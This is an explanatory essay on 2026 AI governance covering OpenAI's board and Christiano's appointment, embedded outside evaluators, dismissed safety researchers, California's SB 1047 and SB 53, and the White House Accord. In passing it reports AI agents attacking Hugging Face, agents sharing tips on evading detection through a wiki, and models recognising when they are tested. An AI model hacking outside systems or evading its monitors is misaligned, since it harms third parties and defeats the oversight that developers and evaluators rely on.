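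The weak point is the overlap between the boards. In September 2026 nine people, including Altman, appear to have sat on both the foundation's board and the company's. If the foundation had to overrule the company's directors, most of its board members would be overruling themselves. A veto over releases also comes too late to prevent harm that begins during testing, as the attack on Hugging Face did. The committee's power to require safeguards may apply earlier, but it is less clear that the committee could stop a training run. Outsiders will find it hard to judge the committee until it is known to have used its powers against management's wishes.

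### Paul Christiano joins the board

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's early work on RLHF, to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. He can attend the company's board meetings but can't vote. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models, and will withdraw from all the center's work on OpenAI and all its model evaluations.

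Christiano said in a personal statement that he now saw a meaningful risk of losing control of AI very soon. One reason was recursive self-improvement. He thought that within six months of AI systems fully taking over AI research, algorithms could improve more than they had in the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other reason was that developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power and hide their actions. He thought recent incidents had shown that this danger was more than theoretical.

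He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and stressed that these were rough personal beliefs. The estimates imply that he expected the annual risk to rise, because if the first year passes safely, the remaining risk is about 11.5% over the following two years, or nearly 6% a year.

Christiano didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk a lot if it "rises to the occasion", by slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about its safeguards. He asked people to judge the company by behaviour they could check from outside.

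Richard Ngo was dismayed by the appointment. He said that working with OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave with less integrity. He thinks the movement's most important task is to understand how AI companies captured so much of it, and that this requires people to speak plainly about those companies. He took the appointment as a commitment not to. He gave up his membership of Constellation, a research centre where many safety groups work, because he thought Christiano's outlook had shaped its strategy more than anyone else's.

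One reader replied that a movement can use both people who join powerful institutions and argue from within and people who stay outside and say what they think. Another asked why these roles should be mutually exclusive. A third found the statement unusually stark for Christiano, even if his new position had softened it.

The statement gives each side some support. The director is not keeping quiet about AI, since he publicly puts the chance of catastrophe within three years at 15%. But he also wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and an independent expert would be most useful for criticising those practices. The case for the appointment therefore depends on what he can do in private, which Ngo and other outsiders will find hard to see.

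When Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, the company had departing staff sign an agreement that barred them from criticising it or even mentioning the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo later refused to sign it. One reader pointed out that Christiano had never said whether he signed, and asked whether he would speak up as a director when something went wrong if he had kept quiet about the agreement. Christiano confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement and hadn't addressed it publicly. He disagreed with one critic's account of its legal and practical effect, and said he held no OpenAI shares when he joined the government and still held none. Another reader, who had shared the concern, found his explanation fairly reasonable.

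The admission affects how to read the earlier record. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI's strategy from Christiano's time there, and for some years afterwards an agreement that outsiders didn't know about gave Christiano a reason not to offer any. He may have had nothing harsher to say, but secret agreements of this kind make it impossible for anyone else to tell.

### What outside evaluators need

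A board that depends on management for information can be misled, as Toner said OpenAI's board was. Outside evaluators could give directors and the public a second source of information. They would need access to the right material, enough time to study it, freedom to publish, and funding from outside the company.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why outside evaluators need more than access to a finished model. A model may do harm inside the company long before release. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And models increasingly recognise tests, so good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

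METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why outside evaluators need enough time. OpenAI planned for METR to spend two days on its premises, but the data proved too limited, and OpenAI invited the team back twice.

METR is fairly independent financially. It relies on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of frontier laboratories. It does use a significant amount of free access to the companies' models. In August, METR reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months, so displeasing a laboratory probably wouldn't threaten its finances.

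Social independence is harder to achieve. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, and quotes its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works out of Constellation, which hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at a firm would normally have to step aside from auditing it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

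The point about authority is the most serious. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors, while a company can end a voluntary arrangement with evaluators whenever it likes. The company would have to explain why, which gives the evaluators some protection.

### Access at Anthropic and at OpenAI

Nolan reported that the employee-like access Amodei promised in September would be permanent and that evaluators could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

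Altman had matched Amodei's promise. OpenAI worked with METR during the summer and autumn. In October METR reported gaps in how the company monitored AI agents on its own systems, and OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. But the wider programme OpenAI announced on 16 November was a set of pilots. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' inner workings).

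| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| **Access** | Like an employee's | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| **What the company can keep out of the report** | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and any results about internal-only models |

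Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. But Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, will report which of its requests for access the company refused, and will give the foundation's Safety and Security Committee a complete version of its findings. The complete version could matter a lot because it gives the committee evidence that management hasn't edited.

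Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement signed in September, without mentioning that promise. He also thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. METR's part is more independent. In the first phase, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far and choose what to examine within that run.

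Critics objected most to the limits on talking to staff. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

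Whether evaluators learn of a problem can depend on who chooses the employees they interview. Suppose one employee in 20 knows about a serious problem. Evaluators who interview 15 people at random have a 54% chance of meeting at least one who knows, and with 60 interviews the chance is 95%. If the company picks the 15, the chance could be zero even if nobody means to hide the problem, because managers will naturally suggest the people who know the official procedures best.

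Anthropic gave METR better access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. But Anthropic removed from the public version a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to disclose the removal and to state its main conclusions about risk.

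METR wrote an earlier review under weaker terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. A company that shows an evaluator little has little to cut, so the number of cuts is a poor measure of openness. Deep access tends to produce reports that readers must partly take on trust.

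Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, explains why trust is a weak basis here. No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator can't check a company against a standard as an accountant can. Experts have to argue over the evidence, which they can't do without seeing it. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Anthropic's concern about helping competitors is also reasonable, and safety advocates should share it. A partial solution would be to let several rival teams of evaluators see the same secret evidence and publish where they disagree.

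Even with these limits, METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish the review two weeks before the company sold shares to the public. That is decent evidence that Anthropic's evaluators can publish unwelcome findings, at least when those findings don't call for stopping anything.

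### Three dismissals

Evaluators also need employees who feel safe talking to them. At the start of October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang managed safety programmes and had coined the term "pacing" as used in the employees' open letter, which 394 OpenAI staff signed.

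OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't give specific reasons.

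The researchers replied on 8 October with a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight groups. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, denied leaking the story about Astra's architecture, which they said had damaged their own work. Each also had a separate explanation:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job.
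- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter describes him as having kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- **Wang** had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked for that access to end, that the IT department failed to remove it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes.

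The two accounts conflict most over how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers wrote that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". If the researchers are right, someone could have broken a rule that hardly existed at the time. The researchers may also have done good safety work and still shared something they plainly shouldn't have. Outsiders don't know what information was involved, who received it, which written rule applied, or whether OpenAI would have treated a product engineer the same way.

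In an earlier case, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* (April 2024) that OpenAI had dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team. Aschenbrenner later said the supposed leak was a document about future safety measures that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. The similarity between the cases may suggest a pattern, but much of the evidence for it comes from people who lost their jobs.

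The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to outside evaluators, whatever OpenAI's motive was. Employees who don't know exactly what they may share will share less than they are allowed to. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to set out exactly how staff may work with outside safety groups. They also feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR or narrow its access. OpenAI kept METR, but the November programme was narrower than Altman had promised. Nobody outside OpenAI has shown a link between the dismissals and the narrower programme.

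### Does the safety movement seek power?

Board seats, jobs in government and positions inside laboratories all give people power over what others build. Ngo had criticised the pursuit of such power in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), while he was still at OpenAI. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. His examples included raising a lot of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, favouring people worried about AI risk for jobs and grants, and trying to prevent the release of research and model weights.

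Ngo thought the safety community sought power more than most advocacy groups do, because its members think in terms of results, feel that time is short, and concentrate on persuading elites. He wasn't accusing anyone of selfishness, and he accepted that nobody achieves much without some power. But in his view, outsiders can't check the members' motives, so they judge the movement by who ends up in control, and they resist it. He saw this resistance in the criticism of unreleased models and in the rise of a movement for faster, open-source AI. He expected it to get worse as AI became more valuable and people who are very good at winning power joined in.

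OpenAI's directors used an ordinary legal power when they dismissed the chief executive in 2023, yet Hetzner called the dismissal an unsuccessful "coup" and described Toner as one of its "ringleaders". When four directors dismiss a chief executive without showing their evidence, many people will see them as plotters, even if their reasons are good.

Ngo recommended doing work that informs the public or prevents anyone from gaining too much control, and choosing leaders more for their competence than for how worried they are about AI. He also wanted advocates to stop seeing it as their job to ensure that everything goes well, because people who believe that will try to control anyone who might disrupt their plan. One reader later replied that this advice had turned out to be nearly irrelevant. The reader argued that American politics polarises almost any subject voters care about, so AI safety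 would meet organised opposition however modestly its supporters behaved.

That is a good reason not to expect too much from modesty, but some strategies are still more provocative than others. An evaluator who publishes evidence doesn't take decisions away from anyone, and opponents can use the evidence too. A director can stop a release, which is far more useful if the danger is real, but before she tries, she will need evidence that convinces employees and investors.

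## California's frontier AI law and the White House Accord

A company can usually rewrite the rules that let its board stop a release, and it can end a voluntary arrangement with evaluators, but a law is harder to escape. California's governor vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024 and signed another in 2025 that mostly requires companies to disclose what they do about safety. The federal government preferred a voluntary agreement, which six companies signed in September 2026.

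### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" (quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*). Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could help cause critical harm, such as mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure costing at least $500 million. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not have released the model.

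This was close to what 16 companies had promised in Seoul that May, when they agreed not to deploy models whose risks they couldn't keep tolerable. Under the Seoul agreement each company judged its own compliance, but SB 1047 would have let the state sue a developer that hadn't been careful enough.

Prominent researchers took opposite sides. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill and thought it required very little, given the danger. Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it. Li worried that developers would stop sharing open models if they could be liable for what others did with them, and that universities would suffer. LeCun, then at Meta, wanted governments to regulate uses of AI rather than research. The $100 million threshold addresses only part of Li's objection. No university was training models on that scale, but academics depend on models that large companies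 choose to give away.

OpenAI, Google and Meta also opposed the bill, and OpenAI argued that regulation of this kind should be federal. Anthropic obtained amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of the leading laboratories supported the bill. Most of the companies didn't welcome it, even though it would have bound their rivals too. This suggests that competition wasn't the only thing stopping them from being careful, although a company could reasonably have doubted that a Californian law would bind its competitors in China.

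The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) begins by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The Hill reported that Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

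That is a fair criticism, but it probably wasn't decisive, since the law Newsom signed a year later has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and does nothing about smaller models. The biggest change was in what it requires developers to do.

### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on frontier AI. They recommended more transparency, and Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, largely on their report. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action had sponsored SB 1047, and they promised further work on legislation in their press release *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). An analysis of SB 53 by the California Legislature (2025) lists Encode and Economic Security California Action as sponsors again, together with the Secure AI Project.

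SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue would therefore be exempt from those duties.

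The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

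A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks, including risks from models it uses only internally. It must review the framework every year. When it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state a summary of the risk from internal use, normally every three months.

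| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Before training** | Security, a safety plan and a way to shut the model down | No specific safeguards |
| **Before release** | Take reasonable care, and don't release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a report on the risks |
| **Outside audit** | Every year | None, but disclose any use of outside evaluators |
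| **Reporting an incident** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| **Largest fine** | 10% of the cost of computing power for training, or 30% for repeat offences, if there was harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 allows a company to release a model that poses a frightening risk, as long as the company reports the risk honestly and its own framework permits the release. The company writes that framework and can weaken it at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and did nothing to prevent the change.

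But the law makes it harder for companies to break their safety promises quietly. Since 2026, a company can be fined for lying about its risks or for ignoring its own safety policy, which previously risked only embarrassment. This probably matters most for developers that had treated their policies as publicity.

### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that SB 53 protects people who tell regulators or their employer about a danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, or about violations of the law. Large developers must also provide a way to report such dangers anonymously inside the company, and regularly update the person who made the report on what they are doing about it.

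These rules would have been of limited use to the researchers who lost or left their jobs in 2026. The new protection against retaliation covers employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents. That could include a safety researcher such as Tomek Korbak, but probably not Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining. It covers reports to the authorities and to certain people inside the company, whereas Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR. Telling a journalist isn't protected either. (Another Californian law protects employees in general who report lawbreaking to the authorities, but most of what worries safety advocates is legal.)

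Extending the protection to approved evaluators would be a modest amendment. It would help most at companies where staff aren't sure what they may tell on-site evaluators.

### The first year

An early dispute showed how hard it can be to enforce a rule that a company wrote for itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, which the company hadn't applied. OpenAI answered that these were required only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that it had complied with the law. The disputed passage was ambiguous, and OpenAI had written it. The Midas Project couldn't sue, because only the state's attorney general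 can do so over a breach.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers stolen model weights and loss of control of a model only if someone is killed or injured, and it covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The only other case is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

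The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models injured nobody, so OpenAI might not have had to report it. The earlier episode, in which its agents used a German wiki to share tips on evading detection, looks closer to deceiving the developer, but OpenAI could argue that the episode didn't increase the risk of catastrophe enough to require a report. Californians can't easily find out how the company interpreted the law, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public-records act. The state won't publish anonymized summaries until 2027.

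This secrecy is reasonable because a detailed report could teach others how to carry out an attack. But it means the state itself has to notice when a company reports too little, which will be hard for an office that receives only what the company chooses to send.

### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act is similar to SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes included cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect in 2027. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI is one way to comply with the AI Act, which is mandatory. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce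 severe risks whether or not they sign the code, and its computing threshold for these models is a tenth of California's. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Congress could override, or pre-empt, the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 his administration asked Congress for a national framework that would replace many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains valid unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down.

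A national law might be stricter or weaker. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June, would treat safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. By that standard, safeguards on a model with $2 trillion in expected benefits could be acceptable even if they left a 1% chance of $100 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is only $1 trillion. Most safety advocates would also want a fixed limit on the risk.

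### Federal rules that nobody could read

The Trump administration at first opposed new safety rules, but it became more interested in testing during 2026. In May, the Commerce Department signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order in June led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order.

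The administration finished the framework in August and declined to publish it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) complained that Congress couldn't write good rules without seeing it, and that the public should be able to oversee how the government reviews AI. Smaller laboratories also objected on commercial grounds. Nolan (2026) reported that critics feared private rules might give some companies a head start. Officials had gone through the document with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, among others, while competitors had to guess what it contained.

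The government could also act forcefully without a testing law. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says that in June the administration used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The center called this use of export controls unprecedented. So the government can already take an American company's model off the market, but companies have no published standard for predicting when it will.

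### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should have:

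- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether someone fixes the faults it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that hears from everyone else

The arrangement resembles the way large companies check their financial accounts. It goes further than SB 53 by covering training, involving an outside auditor and calling for companies to fix the problems they find, but it doesn't require them to publish the auditor's findings.

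Zuckerberg drafted the Accord, according to Semafor and Politico accounts cited in *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026). He had discussed the idea with the Speaker of the House at a state dinner, then sent a draft to the other executives. Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed on it, but they didn't sign.

A company that breaks the Accord faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it "a start" and that David Sacks announced that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal safety team can't do much if managers are free to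 ignore it, so the directors' committee may be the most useful part of the Accord.

The original text had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
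| **31 January 2027** | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| **31 January 2027** | Aim to hold a meeting of independent directors to review compliance |

The last item is weakly worded. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement as saying only that companies "will aim" to have the committee meet. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and each company sets its own minimum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, so hiring an auditor may require nothing new of them. The hiring deadline should matter more for companies without outside evaluators.

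Still, the Accord is more specific than earlier promises. In July 2023, seven companies gave President Biden voluntary commitments that included some outside oversight. O'Brien and Miller noted for the Associated Press that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Three years later, the Accord includes a date for hiring an auditor, but the public doesn't yet know what the auditor must check.

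SB 53 could make some of these promises enforceable. If a company writes its auditor and its directors' committee into the framework it publishes in California, it must follow those commitments or risk a fine. It could remove them later, but it would have to explain why in public. Advocates could therefore ask each signatory to put the Accord's four layers into its California framework. A company that refused would have to explain why it didn't want its White House promise to be enforceable.

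### Could a fine change a laboratory's choice?

SB 53's largest fine, $1 million, is small for any company that has to pay it. A company with annual revenue of $500 million, the minimum for a large developer, takes in that much in about 18 hours. One with revenue of $50 billion, a reasonable figure for a leading laboratory in 2026, does so in under 11 minutes.

In the two-company example, slowing down is never worthwhile if the penalty *p* is below 1 and always worthwhile if it is above 2. To apply this to real fines, suppose each unit is worth $1 billion, the company has revenue of $50 billion, and the computing power for its next model costs $1 billion.

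| Fine | Amount | Penalty *p* | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53, one violation** | $1 million | 0.001 | Goes fast |
| **SB 1047, first violation** | $100 million | 0.1 | Goes fast |
| **SB 1047, repeat violation** | $300 million | 0.3 | Goes fast |
| **EU AI Act, 3% of revenue** | $1.5 billion | 1.5 | Goes slow if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will |

California would need to find more than 1,000 violations of SB 53 before fines could make a difference in this example. Even the European fine is less powerful than it looks, because these laws punish companies for failing to take specified precautions or publish specified documents, not for going fast. A company that meets those requirements can race without being fined. The fines may be large enough for what they punish, since publishing an honest report takes only some staff time, and few companies would risk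 a lawsuit and bad headlines to avoid it.

Disclosure can also add to the penalty because customers and employees may leave a company that reports something alarming. If their departures cost the company 2% of its revenue, *p* rises by 1. But investors seem hard to deter. They bought Anthropic's shares even though the company warned in its leaked prospectus, as Basu notes, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

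Verification works differently because it raises *q*, each company's confidence that its rival is going slow. In the two-company example with a penalty below 1, this achieves nothing, because each company would rather race even if it knew the other had stopped. Verification could help if the companies can respond to each other over time, so that each knows that cheating will make its rival speed up again. It would help most in Katja Grace's game, where the danger is great enough that neither player wants to build first and each needs only to be sure that the other will hold off. The value of the Accord's auditors therefore depends partly on how frightened the companies are and on whether their rivals learn what the auditors found.

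Blocking a release would be a much bigger threat than any of the fines. If a company expects a new model to bring in $2 billion a month, a two-month ban would cost it $4 billion in revenue, so *p* is 4. The company would have a strong reason to make the model safe enough to pass, whatever its rivals did.

### Amodei's case for mandatory testing

In June 2026, three months before he called for pacing, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the time had come to give the government this power. He explained that Anthropic had earlier settled for less because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly how the dangers would appear or how best to test for them. A detailed law might have forced companies to do useless paperwork while missing the real risks. Transparency would show what the risks were, and legislators could then write better-aimed rules. Anthropic therefore supported SB 53,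 the RAISE Act and a law in Illinois.

Amodei thought the evidence had now arrived, mainly because Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could seriously threaten computer security. As the next step, he proposed rules similar to those for aircraft. An independent tester would check every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a government-authorised private organisation. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, but only on these four grounds and with protection against political favouritism. Companies would also have to secure their weights and report incidents promptly.

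The argument from evidence is persuasive. Advocates of transparency had said it would prepare the way for stronger rules. Once companies had disclosed that their models were breaking into other people's computers, it would have been odd to keep asking only for transparency.

The best objection is that the tests may not be good enough to support a legal decision. Anthropic couldn't tell whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Regulators would rarely block a model if they had to prove it was dangerous, and developers might never release one if they had to prove it was safe. Amodei's proposal doesn't settle who has the burden of proof, which matters at least as much as the list of dangers. Developers should have to show that models that could cause a catastrophe are safe, since they have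 most of the evidence and chose to build the models. Legislators could apply a less strict rule to models well below that level, to limit the harm from mistakes.

Like the veto held by OpenAI's safety committee, a test before release comes too late to stop harm during development. A developer can also use a model to speed up AI research without ever releasing it. Amodei's November proposal for a waiting period before such internal use would partly fill this gap.

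Others fear giving the government so much power, but the export controls on Fable and Mythos had much the same effect. A law with published criteria and a right of appeal would limit the government more than the arrangement Anthropic faced in June.

### Does regulation protect the leaders?

Critics have long suspected that big AI companies want regulation because it keeps smaller ones out. There is some support for this, since a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If testing a model costs $10 million, that would be 2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but 0.02% for one that earns $50 billion. Large companies can also afford lawyers, and they get to know the regulators.

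The companies' behaviour only partly supports the suspicion. OpenAI, Google and Meta would have had the most to gain from a law that drove out their smaller rivals, yet they opposed SB 1047. Anthropic has supported several laws, and its proposal for mandatory testing would bind Anthropic too, but a leading company with a large safety staff might pass the tests more easily than its competitors. Legislators could keep testing and reduce this problem by exempting small companies whose models are well below the frontier, funding the tests with a levy based on revenue, and publishing the standards so that everyone can prepare. The federal framework, by contrast, was secret. It was also voluntary, but informal arrangements can favour the companies involved in them at least as much as laws do.

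### Safety research without enforcement

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues for binding rules on the grounds that good safety research can be worse than none if nobody requires laboratories to use its results. When only careful laboratories adopt each new safeguard, they slow down, and investors move their money to faster companies. Those companies' better models then help them build the next ones, and eventually a reckless company leads the field.

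Suppose a careful and a reckless laboratory each have a 50% chance of being first to build a very powerful system. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if the careful one is first and 30% if the reckless one is, so the total risk is 20%. Researchers then invent a safeguard that halves the danger from any laboratory that uses it. Only the careful laboratory uses it, and the resulting delay cuts its chance of being first to 20%. The safeguard has then raised the total risk to 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30%, or 25%. If a law makes both laboratories use it and their chances of being first stay equal, the risk falls to 10%.

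The result depends on how much the safeguard slows the careful laboratory. In this example, research without enforcement backfires only if that laboratory's chance of being first falls below 40%. By the post's own account, its weakest premise is that caution greatly slows a laboratory. Businesses may prefer to buy from safer companies, and an accident could set a reckless company back. That Anthropic spent more than most on safeguards and still attracted enormous investment suggests that the premise is too strong. But the post also cites the Pentagon's decision to treat Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use its models, which shows that refusing some work can be expensive.

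The argument is therefore a poor reason to do less safety research, and the post favors spending more on policy without cutting research. It is a much better reason to worry about expensive safeguards that only one company has adopted. A law should cover those first, because a cheap safeguard will probably spread anyway, while a company that pays for an expensive one gives its less careful rivals an advantage.
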